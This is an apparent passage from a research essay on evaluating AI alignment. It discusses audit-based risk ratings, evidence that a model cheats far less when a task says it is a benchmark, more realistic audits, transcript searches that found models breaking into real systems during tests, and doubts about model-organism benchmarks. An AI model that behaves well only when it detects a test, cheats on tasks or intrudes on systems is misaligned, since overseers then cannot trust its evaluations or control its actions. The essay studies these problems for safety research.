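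Confirmed incidents have changed Anthropic's view of the risk. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioral audit and rated the alignment risk as very low. In September, after several incidents were disclosed, Anthropic raised the rating to low in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which did slightly worse on the audit. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with a rating of low for the next model, but regards such marginal judgments as a matter of "vibes".

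Using audit scores to claim that one model is more aligned than another also requires invariance, which may fail if one model is better at recognizing a test. In a quick and tentative experiment, the LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 percentage points to 46.

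Anthropic measures how often its models recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that this recognition had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much the recognition changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much of an improvement in audit scores comes from better behavior.

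More realistic tests would help if models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tools and codebases. A judge comparing audits with real coding sessions then mistook the audit for the real session 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as it had in the less realistic audits, which is mildly reassuring about older audits of that model. This result is much weaker evidence about Fable 5.2, which seems to react more strongly to signs of a test.

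A search through old transcripts has the same weaknesses as an audit. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems and found three, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

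Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, and developers could do more of it. But all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are similar. The scan may be good at finding that kind of incident and worse at others, which would be another case of spectrum bias.

### Do these results undermine model-organism benchmarks?

Szablewski and colleagues write that their findings cast "substantial doubt" on current model organisms as stand-ins for real models. Casademunt and colleagues similarly worry that a planted behavior may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the tool's merits. If so, a high detection rate may mainly show that the tool is good at detecting fine-tuning.

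Sheshadri and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from similar evidence. They think researchers should stay uncertain about which models are realistic and validate each tool on many kinds of model. Szablewski and colleagues recommend much the same, so the two groups disagree more about how much the results will be worth than about what to do next. *How to train your model organism* also suggests building model organisms that keep the original model's abilities and style.

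Reporting results separately for each training route is enough to support claims that compare tools. It shows readers where a tool fails, and a tool that does well on ten very different routes deserves more trust than one tested on a single route. It would also have prevented anyone from overinterpreting the 58%.

For clean results, testing several routes is enough only if the route behind a real behavior is effectively a random draw from the same population as the tested routes. With four tested routes, the chance that the real one is harder to detect than all of them would then be one in five, and with 19 it would be one in 20, so testing more routes would improve the worst-case claim. Critics object that real misbehavior isn't such a draw, because researchers tested only routes they found convenient. Natural cases such as the censored models can test this assumption. If the detection rates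 on a dozen of them mostly fell within the range found on model organisms, the worst-case claim would deserve some trust.
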